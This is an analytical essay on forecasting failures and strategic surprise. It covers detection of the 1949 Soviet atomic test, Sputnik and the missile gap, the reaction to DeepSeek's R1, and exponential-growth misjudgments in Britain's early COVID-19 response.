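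The Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date in the estimates and nearly four years before the most probable one. Later accounts often give a different gap. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the test at least five years ahead of the estimates, but the July 1948 memorandum they cite does not support that. Houghton gives 1953 as the earliest probable date, which confuses the earliest date with the most probable one. Hillenkoetter understated the gap when he told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only "a few months", because he counted from the date he had called remotely possible. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives one to four years, which is close. An estimate with two dates lets people pick the one that suits them, and Betts made a similar complaint about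 hedged assessments.

In a report of June 1947, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from there to their first test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the absolute lower limit for a Soviet test. In fact the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and the test came 32 months later, in August 1949. The analysts were almost exactly right about how long the Soviet scientists would need, but they set the starting point about half a year too late.

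That extrapolation was off by less than five months. The analysts treated it as a worst case and moved their main estimate towards 1953, mainly because they believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They based this on prewar geological surveys, and by 1947 they had evidence against it. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Steury writes that the only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal. Shipping papers showed three railway cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Nikolaus Riehl, the Auergesellschaft's former uranium expert, worked.

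Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They rejected the implication because they thought known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, trusting a survey from the 1930s over a shipment that a spy had documented in 1947. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly physicists and engineers, were uncomfortable with evidence from spies. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case at the time, attributed the rejection to hubris.

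Gordon Arneson reasoned similarly in his State Department note on the July 1949 estimate. He reported definite proof of a large heavy-water programme and "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, though he added that a graphite reactor could not be dismissed. The first Soviet reactors used graphite. There was also evidence of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, the other bomb material, and this had kept mid-1950 in the estimate. Arneson allowed that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract. He expected the uranium mines in Saxony to run out in about a year, but they were still producing in 1990.

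The analysts also assumed that espionage had not helped. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb. The Nuclear Museum estimates that spying saved the Soviets six months to two years. If so, it could explain the whole gap between the test and mid-1950, but not the whole gap between the test and mid-1953. Soviet scientists had also begun earlier than most Americans believed. A later study for the RAND Corporation, described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, used mostly unclassified sources to date Soviet atomic work to the war years.

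Finally, few people were working on the question. Steury found that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was busy with Berlin and the Italian elections. Despite considerable alarm, it correctly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, which may have made it less concerned about Soviet atomic work as well.

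### Alert 112

Lewis Strauss, a former banker, was a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear work. In spring 1947 he asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test, and learned that nobody was. At the time, naval intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1952 at the earliest. Strauss pressed for a monitoring system anyway, and in September General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the job to the air force.

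In an article for the CIA's internal journal, Northrup and Rock describe how the American detection system was developed. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive dust high into the atmosphere, and the prevailing winds would carry dust from the Soviet Union eastwards over the Pacific. The air force practised on real debris from American nuclear tests at Eniwetok in the spring of 1948. Weather planes already flew regular long-range routes, so technicians fitted some of them with filter papers, which the crews changed every few hours without knowing what they were for.

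The air force first asked for $30 million for detection, but officials cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. A committee under Oppenheimer would support little beyond the study of debris, because listening for distant explosions looked unpromising.

After the 1948 tests, a filter reading of 100 counts a minute set off an alert. On 1 August 1949 the air force lowered this threshold to 50. Technicians treated every alert as a possible Soviet test until they could explain it. By the end of August they had investigated 111 alerts, and Burr (2009) reports that all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

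On 3 September a B-29 flew from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet. One of its filter papers gave 85 counts a minute, which was below the old threshold, but a second gave 153, so the old threshold would probably still have caught the flight. Staff in Alaska reported to the data centre in Washington, where a chart from the previous day's briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

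Northrup's staff ordered more flights to find out whether the plane had flown through the edge or the middle of a radioactive cloud. By 16 September the planes had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. The Americans also warned the British that the cloud would pass north of Scotland, and British planes sampled it there. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed it.

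A high reading showed only that something was radioactive. On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) gave Truman four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano in northern Japan had been active on 2 September.

Chemical analysis could distinguish a bomb from a volcano or a reactor leak. Fission produces many radioactive substances in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate, so a chemist can work out the date of an explosion from the ratio between two of them. Barium-140 loses half its activity in about 13 days, and zirconium-95 in about 64. Ten days after an explosion, some 58% of the barium and 90% of the zirconium remain, so the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen to about 65% of its starting value. A volcano produces no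 fresh fission products. A reactor makes them continuously for months, so different pairs of substances from a leak would give different ages. A bomb makes them all in an instant, so the ages agree. The measurement could therefore settle whether a bomb had exploded, as the water message had settled the Japanese target before Midway.

Tracerlab, a private company under contract to the air force, analysed the filters, and Los Alamos analysed a sample independently. Navy chemists had a third line of evidence from rainwater, which they had collected on clean aluminium roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska. They had concentrated the radioactive matter in it with aluminium sulphate, which city waterworks use to remove silt, and had asked for $80,000 for a network of such stations. Friedman and colleagues reported on 22 September that the fission had probably occurred no earlier than 24 August.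 The navy's rainwater later yielded plutonium, whose composition showed that it came from an explosion and not a reactor accident.

Meanwhile, an official panel that had been reviewing the programme since the spring recommended ending its research phase and cutting its budget below what the air force had already committed. Higher officials approved the recommendation by 16 September. The air force office had to explain what was then in its laboratories to get the order reversed.

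Bush then chaired a panel that included Oppenheimer. It reviewed the data and the alternative explanations and concluded that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Truman still had doubts, and as late as January 1953 he told a reporter that he was not sure the Russians could make a working bomb. Secrecy kept the news from the CIA's own estimators. On 20 September, three days before the announcement, they issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

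On 23 September officials were meeting in the White House to discuss the wording and timing of a statement, and some wanted to wait a few days for more chemical analysis. They then learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to break, and Truman announced the test at once, 25 days after the explosion and 20 days after the first reading. Burr writes that the Soviet leaders were probably stunned, since they had kept the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect one.

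After the Soviet test, American intelligence began to overestimate Soviet capabilities. In October 1949 air force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons even at the end of 1951. Later in the 1950s American analysts also overestimated Soviet missiles.

The forecasters had the harder task. They had to reconstruct a secret programme from scraps and fill the gaps with assumptions, so a mistaken belief about uranium could influence their estimate more than a railway manifest. The detection office needed only one physical trace, which the Soviet government could not contain after testing in the open air. The office also learned from its 111 false alerts, each of which came with an explanation. Technicians discovered, for example, that some planes still carried contamination from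 the American tests. The forecasters got no such correction between 1946 and the day of the test, and their predicted dates became more precise but no more accurate.

False alarms also did little harm. An alert meant extra flights and laboratory work, so the air force could set a low threshold and leave the chemists to sort out the results. By contrast, mobilizing Israel's reserves on equally weak evidence would have been ruinous. The system existed because Strauss asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

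But the filters could only reveal a bomb that already existed. If Washington had interpreted the calcium shipments correctly in 1947, it would have had two years to plan for the bomb.

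## Sputnik: an expected event, a shocked public and an overestimated rival

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 184 pounds and sent out a steady radio beep. Many Americans were as shocked as they had been by the Soviet atomic test eight years earlier. But officials in Washington had thought a Soviet satellite likely for nearly two years. They misjudged how much the public and America's allies would care, and in the uproar that followed many Americans came to believe in a Soviet missile force that did not exist.

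### More than ten years' notice

In the spring of 1946 Major General Curtis LeMay, who oversaw research for the US Army's air forces, gave Project RAND three weeks to find out whether a satellite was feasible. RAND was then a research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its report, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), argued that a satellite was feasible and predicted repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. In a follow-up paper nine months later, James Lipp, who headed RAND's missile division, asked readers to imagine "the consternation and admiration that would be felt here" if another nation put up a satellite first. He gave no date and named no country.

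The idea of launching a satellite had few influential supporters until scientists began planning the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the earth by nearly 70 countries that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The organizers called for satellite launches at a meeting in Rome in October 1954, with American and Soviet scientists present. According to a NASA history, Radio Moscow announced in January 1955 that a launch might come in the near future. The same month, according to VOA, CIA director Allen Dulles wrote to the defence secretary that the first nation to succeed would gain "incalculable international prestige".

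Eisenhower's advisers agreed on paper, writing in the National Security Council's *Draft Statement of Policy on U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955) that "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" would go to the first nation to launch a satellite. The council approved the policy on 26 May 1955. The president's press secretary announced the satellite plan at the end of July in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), and the Soviet government soon declared that it would launch satellites too.

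That autumn the administration had to choose a rocket. The army offered one based on its existing Redstone missile. The navy offered Vanguard, an unclassified project with better scientific instruments, but two of its stages were still in development and it would be ready about a year later than the army's rocket. The administration chose Vanguard. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a 2017 article in the CIA's journal, that this risked letting the Soviet Union launch first.

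In December 1955, CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later they thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if Soviet leaders spared no cost, and by October 1956 they had settled on early 1957. In March 1957, the intelligence agencies jointly judged in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957) that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to launch the first satellite and was capable of doing so that year.

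The evidence grew during 1957 but never included an exact launch date. In April analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing to launch something. In May Dulles showed the president photographs from the U-2 spy plane of a second missile range, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. These signs were consistent with either a satellite launch or a test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Soviet Union did carry out in August. On 5 July Dulles wrote that the information on timing was too sketchy to estimate a probability. Twelve days later the CIA had a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague, "we will launch it this September or October".

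Other Soviet remarks suggested a later launch. In 1956 Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA took to be the programme's leading scientist, said that the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. In the last days before the launch, a Soviet scientist told a conference in Washington that the satellite was still undergoing tests, and Sputnik went up on the conference's final day.

Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. They were defending their own agency, but the dated documents mostly support them. However, the analysts had estimated only when the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite. A CIA reviewer conceded in 1958, "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Another review found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

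According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Dulles told the president that the launch was no surprise, because the agencies had judged the Soviet Union capable of it "any time after November 1957". By that forecast, Sputnik was a month early. Dulles or the note-taker probably got the date wrong, since the written estimates had been giving early 1957.

### Why Eisenhower stayed calm

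Five days after the launch, Eisenhower (1957) explained in *The President's News Conference* why he was calm. The American satellite was a scientific project, due by the end of 1958. Its budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million because the scientists wanted better instruments and tracking stations, but nobody had asked for money to go faster. The project was separate from the missile programmes, which had top priority. He said Sputnik itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", though he granted that it proved the Russians had a very powerful rocket. He would not judge the military value of the Soviet ICBM without knowing how accurate it was.

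Eisenhower kept two other considerations to himself. U-2 photographs had persuaded him that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in ICBMs, and his administration wanted other countries to accept "freedom of space" so that American spy satellites could later pass over Soviet territory without a diplomatic dispute. Sputnik had flown over almost every country on earth and none had protested. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council that the Soviets had been very helpful in this respect. Some writers suspect that the administration was content to let the Soviet Union go first for this reason. But committee papers made public later suggest that the issue had little influence on the choice of Vanguard, and that Quarles himself nearly got the army's rocket into the programme.

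Eisenhower was largely right about the military question but misjudged the politics, although CIA officials, his own policy paper and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller had all warned him that prestige was at stake. Rockefeller called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower told reporters that people had mentioned the psychological advantage of being first more than once, but that it had not seemed a reason to hurry. He accepted that a Soviet launch was likely and thought that coming second would do little harm.

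The damage to American standing abroad was apparent within days. At the meeting of 10 October, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, described the first foreign reactions as "pretty somber", particularly in Turkey, Morocco and the Philippines. He said that even the best allies needed assurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States in science and arms. Arthur Larson, who ran the US Information Agency, asked whether the country had plans to be first at the next breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or reaching the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country couldn't set out to beat the Russians in every field. He told everyone who might face Congress or the press to say that they had a good plan and were sticking to it.

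The extent of the shock among ordinary Americans is harder to establish. According to a NASA monograph, some went outside that evening to look for Sputnik, while others stayed in to watch the first episode of the television comedy *Leave It to Beaver*. The alarm is much better documented among journalists and politicians, some of whom stood to gain from it. William Minshall, a Republican congressman from Ohio, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". He had probably never heard the agency's estimates. The CIA had told a few senior members of Congress about the satellite, but according to a January 1958 memorandum, the records of eight missile briefings to two committees did not mention it.

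The information had therefore largely failed to reach Congress. But secrecy cannot explain all of the shock, because the Soviet government had publicly announced that it intended to launch a satellite. On the morning of the launch, The New York Times ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on rocket research, with no mention of a satellite.

### What Washington did next

Officials who met Eisenhower on 8 October worried less about a great Soviet scientific advance than about growing competition in high technology, according to the National Archives' *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957). He planned to carry on as before but changed course within a few months.

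| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 2, about six times as heavy, with a dog on board |
| 7 November 1957 | The Gaither committee briefs the National Security Council, and Eisenhower announces that he has appointed a science adviser, James Killian |
| 6 December 1957 | Vanguard explodes on the launch pad on live television |
| 31 January 1958 | The army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite |
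| 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the act creating the space agency NASA, which opens on 1 October |
| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act |

The army launched Explorer 1 about twelve weeks after it got permission to prepare the satellite. This is good evidence that the United States could have launched a satellite first if Eisenhower had wanted to.

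The Gaither report began before Sputnik, in the spring of 1957, when Eisenhower asked a committee under Rowan Gaither, a former head of the Ford Foundation, to study fallout shelters. The committee widened the subject to all of nuclear defence. By November it was warning that in 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. That was almost $9 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion Eisenhower had just asked Congress for in defence spending. He rejected most of the proposal, but The Washington Post published the gist of the secret report on 20 December, and his critics took it as proof that he was hiding a danger.

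ARPA took charge of advanced projects that the army, navy and air force had been fighting over, and NASA took over civilian space work. The education act provided about a billion dollars over several years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Its supporters had wanted federal money for education long before 1957, and Sputnik let them argue for it on national security grounds.

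Langan Riekhof and Lin list Sputnik as a strategic surprise because a seemingly backward country had launched a satellite first. This describes the reaction of the public and most of Congress, but it poorly describes that of the president's circle, since according to the March estimate the Soviet Union had both the ability and the desire to be first. The size of the achievement did surprise officials, however. Quarles admitted on 10 October that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than he and his colleagues had thought.

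### The missile gap

The R-7, the Soviet ICBM, launched Sputnik, and Americans reasonably concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have missiles that could reach them. In the March 1957 estimate, analysts had admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of a Soviet ICBM programme. They had worked from what Soviet forces would need, what Soviet scientists could do and what the economy could produce. After the August test and Sputnik, the agencies wrote a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The forecasts were as follows.

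| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast or counted |
|---|---|
| March 1957 | The first in service in 1960 or 1961 |
| December 1957 | Up to 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959; possibly 100 a year after that, and 500 two or three years after the first |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

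On the December 1957 schedule, the Soviet Union could have had 500 ICBMs as early as mid-1960. Historians now usually count four launchers in service in 1961, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, or a few more if they include the pads at the test range.

This forecast, like those of the Soviet bomb, depended on a starting date and a rate of building. The first R-7 unit went on duty around the beginning of 1960, so the starting date was six to eighteen months too early. The analysts had got the date right in March 1957, with less evidence, and Sputnik made them less accurate. The forecast number of missiles was much further off, too high by a factor of about a hundred.

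The R-7 was excellent for launching satellites but a poor weapon. It burned liquid oxygen, so crews needed many hours to prepare it, and its launch sites were huge and expensive. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, built a handful and waited for a better missile. He also boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, and the Americans had little evidence to contradict him.

In their March 1957 estimate, the analysts had already assumed that the Soviet Union would build ICBMs as fast as it could. Two paragraphs later, they judged that it would make a major effort to launch the first satellite. Both looked sensible, but only the judgement about the satellite was right, probably because Soviet officials had been publicly announcing a satellite since 1955, whereas the analysts had inferred the missile force from what they thought Soviet generals ought to want. The French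 misjudged Russia in 2022 through similar reasoning.

There was also a clue that the method produced estimates that were too high. At the meeting of 10 October 1957, Dulles reported that intelligence had seen fewer Soviet heavy bombers on airfields than expected, and he wondered whether the Soviet Union was giving up bombers for missiles. He could also have wondered whether his analysts tended to overestimate Soviet production. They did, and the "bomber gap" that had alarmed Congress in 1955 and 1956 was turning out to be imaginary.

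Politics sustained belief in a missile gap. In November 1957 Dulles suggested revealing that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused. Senator Stuart Symington accused the administration of falling behind, and John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The armed services' estimates also tended to match their interests. In August 1960 the air force, which would get most of the new missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the army and navy expected about 50.

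Better photographs settled the question of the missile gap. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union, but in August an American satellite returned the first film from orbit. By the autumn of 1961 such satellites had covered the likely launch areas and found very few sites. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters as early as February that there was no gap. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. By then the United States had several dozen ICBMs, more than the Soviet Union had.

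In the analysts' defence, the danger of missing a real force of 500 missiles justified preparing for more than the best guess, but not presenting the worst case as the best guess. Readers of the December 1957 figures could easily mistake what the Soviet Union could build for what it would build.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that anyone could download. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had been released in full the month before, at a small fraction of the price. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

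Langan Riekhof and Lin hold that R1 shocked officials but not most AI researchers, and blame a lack of contact between the two groups. They also see a failure of imagination, because China watchers did not consider that engineers short of advanced chips might write software tailored to weaker ones. But the three sources they cite for how researchers reacted, what outsiders could have seen and how DeepSeek got round the chip shortage all date from after the release, between 29 January and 4 March 2025. By then everyone knew that R1 mattered, so the fair test is what anyone could have read before 20 January. There was a good deal:

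- In February 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on a mathematical model. It described the training method, a form of trial-and-error learning, that the company later used for R1.
- In May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2 at a price so low that Chinese competitors cut theirs.
- On 20 November 2024 it released a preview of R1. It claimed results on mathematics competition problems comparable to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which was then about two months old.
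- On 26 December 2024 it released V3, the model from which it trained R1. Its engineers reported that the final training run had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. At rental prices the run had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

On the day DeepSeek released V3, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly praised the model for its small budget. In December 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on television that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead of China, but that China had caught up in the past six months. A researcher who followed DeepSeek therefore had strong evidence that a model like R1 was coming within months, though probably not that it would match o1 so closely or that its training recipe would be so simple.

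The explanation that officials and researchers seldom talked has much weaker support. Nobody seems to have published a count of such contacts. Schmidt had chaired a national commission on AI and had plenty of access to officials. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since late 2023, though he too was speaking after the event. The explanation fits investors even less well, because they talk to AI researchers constantly and the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. Lack of contact may well explain why many members of Congress were surprised, as it did in 1957. Others had the facts but, like Eisenhower's advisers, had not worked out how people would react.

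Some of the reaction to R1 was also excessive. Many commentators took the $5.6 million for the full cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek's engineers had said it covered only V3's final training run. Nvidia's share price had recovered by the summer. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, and in April 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of another Nvidia chip, the H20, but it had been tightening such rules since 2022 and might have restricted the H20 anyway. These responses were much smaller than the creation of ARPA and NASA. If a strategic surprise has to force a major change of policy, R1 probably does not qualify.

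## Exponential growth and late data: COVID-19 in early 2020

On 31 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The disease was COVID-19, and by the end of March 2020 governments had told a large part of the world's population to stay at home. Infections in early 2020 did grow rapidly, unlike the missile build-up that American analysts had assumed in 1957, but officials were working from figures that were weeks old.

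### Correcting for old data

Early in an epidemic the number of infections grows exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is T and the data lag by L, the true figure today is larger than the figure in the data by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Suppose that deaths follow infections by 21 days and that 1% of the infected die. One death today implies about 100 infections three weeks ago. If infections double every 3 days, they have doubled seven times since, and about 12,800 people have now caught the virus. If they double every 5 days, the number is about 1,800.

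| Doubling time | Growth over 21 days (deaths) | Infections now, for one death | Growth over 10 days (confirmed cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 128 times | 12,800 | 10 times |
| 5 days | 18 times | 1,800 | 4 times |
| 7 days | 8 times | 800 | 2.7 times |

The last column assumes that symptoms take about five days to appear and a test result takes another five. Confirmed cases therefore reflect more recent infections than deaths do, but they leave out everyone who was never tested.

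The estimate of current infections depends more on the doubling time than on the death rate. It doubles if the disease kills 0.5% of the infected instead of 1%, but rises sevenfold if the doubling time is 3 days instead of 5. A single death is also weak evidence of how many people were infected three weeks earlier. At a 1% death rate, 20 infections have about an 18% chance of producing at least one death, so the real number could have been far from 100.

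Measures against an epidemic also take time to work. SPI-M-O, the British government's committee of epidemic modellers, wrote in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (20 March 2020) that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, which were then doubling every 3 to 5 days. By the same formula, admissions could grow between 7-fold and 128-fold before a decision taken that day had any effect, if nothing else slowed the spread.

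Analysts can sometimes correct for the lag. On 17 January 2020, when China had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London estimated that the true number was about 1,700. By then, three travellers from Wuhan had tested positive in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, and the group assumed that a case took about 10 days to detect. An infected person therefore had about a 1 in 575 chance of flying abroad in that time, so three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in total. The range of uncertainty was wide, from roughly 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was about ten times the official count.

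### How people misjudge exponential growth

In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants estimated less than half of that, and typically two-thirds estimated less than a tenth. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

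According to Timmers and Wagenaar's summary of the result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people extrapolated as if the exponent were only about a fifth of its true value. For the pollution index, that gives a prediction of about 400. Someone who made the same mistake about an epidemic would treat a doubling time of 3 days as if it were 15 days, and would expect infections to grow 2.6-fold in three weeks when they would actually grow 128-fold.

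Timmers and Wagenaar found a partial remedy in inverting the numbers, so that a rising population, for example, becomes a shrinking area of land per person. When 35 students in Utrecht extrapolated falling series, about a quarter gave the mathematically correct answers. More data made estimates worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students in Leiden the same rises as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as large as those who saw three, probably because the gaps between successive numbers looked smaller. If this holds outside the laboratory, people would judge an epidemic to be growing more slowly from daily bulletins than from weekly ones.

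Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and objects that researchers have cited it for decades, and more than ever since the pandemic. The general finding doesn't depend on that study, though. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extrapolated straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. They did better with logarithmic scales, on which steady doubling is a straight line.

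Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked participants to estimate the benefit of cutting a high growth rate to a low one. The participants were highly educated and knew about exponential growth bias, but they still vastly underestimated the benefit. They did better when the question used doubling times. People like this would underestimate both an epidemic and the value of measures against it.

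*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on COVID-19. It reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when American cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 46%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. In the second study, half the participants first read a short note explaining that the number doubled every three days. Their guesses were closer to the real curve, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

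In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half first guessed the number for every third day along the way. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one step, and again they were more supportive of distancing. Apparently people had to work through the doublings to see what the doubling time implied.

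These corrections changed opinions within a single session. Lammers and colleagues did not measure whether participants stayed at home more or whether their new opinions lasted a week. The statistical evidence for the differences in support was also only moderate (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). A German experiment, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, likewise reported that teaching people about the bias raised their approval of distancing, which is also an opinion rather than a behaviour.

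The mathematically correct answer was also not the best forecast. Five doublings would have multiplied American cases by 32 in 15 days, but they rose about ninefold between 23 March and 7 April, because people changed their behaviour and tests were scarce. The bias can't by itself explain why governments were slow, since they employed modellers who could do the calculations. It probably had more effect on the ministers and voters whom the modellers had to convince.

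### Britain from January to March 2020

British scientists had a good deal of warning. SAGE, which advises the government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January. Two days later *The Lancet* published an account of the first 41 hospital patients in Wuhan, six of whom had died. By 27 February SAGE's reasonable worst case for planning was that 80% of the population would catch the virus and 1% of those infected would die. In a country of 67 million, that is more than 500,000 deaths.

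Officials knew much less about how far the virus had already spread in Britain. Until late February, they mainly tested people with symptoms who had recently been in a listed country or had met a known case. This testing could not find an outbreak that began with a traveller from anywhere else. Louis du Plessis and colleagues later used viral genomes to trace the British epidemic to more than a thousand separate introductions, mostly from Spain, France and Italy and very few from China.

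On 18 February SAGE heard that the public health agency could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week, and that it might be able to increase this to fifty. A tenfold increase would keep up with little more than three doublings of infections, which take 10 days if infections double every 3 days and 17 if they double every 5.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision makers from appreciating how far the virus was spreading undetected. Misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that Britain was well prepared made this worse. The Inquiry also blamed a failure to assume that people without symptoms could pass the virus on. On the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, quarantined off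 Japan in February 2020, about half of those who tested positive had no symptoms at the time.

The belief in British preparedness had some outside support. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an American-led ranking of 195 countries, placed the United States first and Britain second. Hallett concluded in her first report that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (BBC News, *What else did Baroness Hallett say?*). The government's strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for an influenza pandemic.

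The wrong doubling time probably did the most damage. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice because infections were doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. On 12 March, when Britain had announced ten deaths, he said that 5,000 to 10,000 people were probably infected. Ten deaths imply about 1,000 infections three weeks earlier. Those would have grown to between 8,000 and 11,300 with a doubling time of six or seven days, which is close to his figure, but to 128,000 with a doubling time of three days.

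The longer doubling time also made waiting seem less dangerous. A week's delay roughly doubles the size of an epidemic if infections double every six or seven days, but makes it about five times as large if they double every three days. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, had warned on 9 March that people might tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. SAGE's members expected that complete suppression would lead to a second peak, and some preferred to have the epidemic in summer rather than in winter, when hospitals are busiest. These were real reasons to time the restrictions carefully, but they applied only if the government had time to wait.

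On 12 March the government stopped testing people outside hospital, at a time when it needed more information about the spread. The Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and that only slowing the spread risked overwhelming the hospitals. On 16 March the government advised households with symptoms to isolate and everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. On 20 March it closed pubs and restaurants, and schools closed that afternoon. That day SPI-M-O thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted immediately.

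The lockdown began on 23 March. Vallance dated the new estimate of the doubling time to the middle of the month, but SAGE's minutes do not record it until the 23rd. The date matters for judging who was slow, because ministers waited a week if they had the estimate on the 16th but acted the same day if they received it on the 23rd.

### What an earlier lockdown might have saved

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone up to 1 July 2020. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown led*, a summary by barristers, gives the reduction as 48%.

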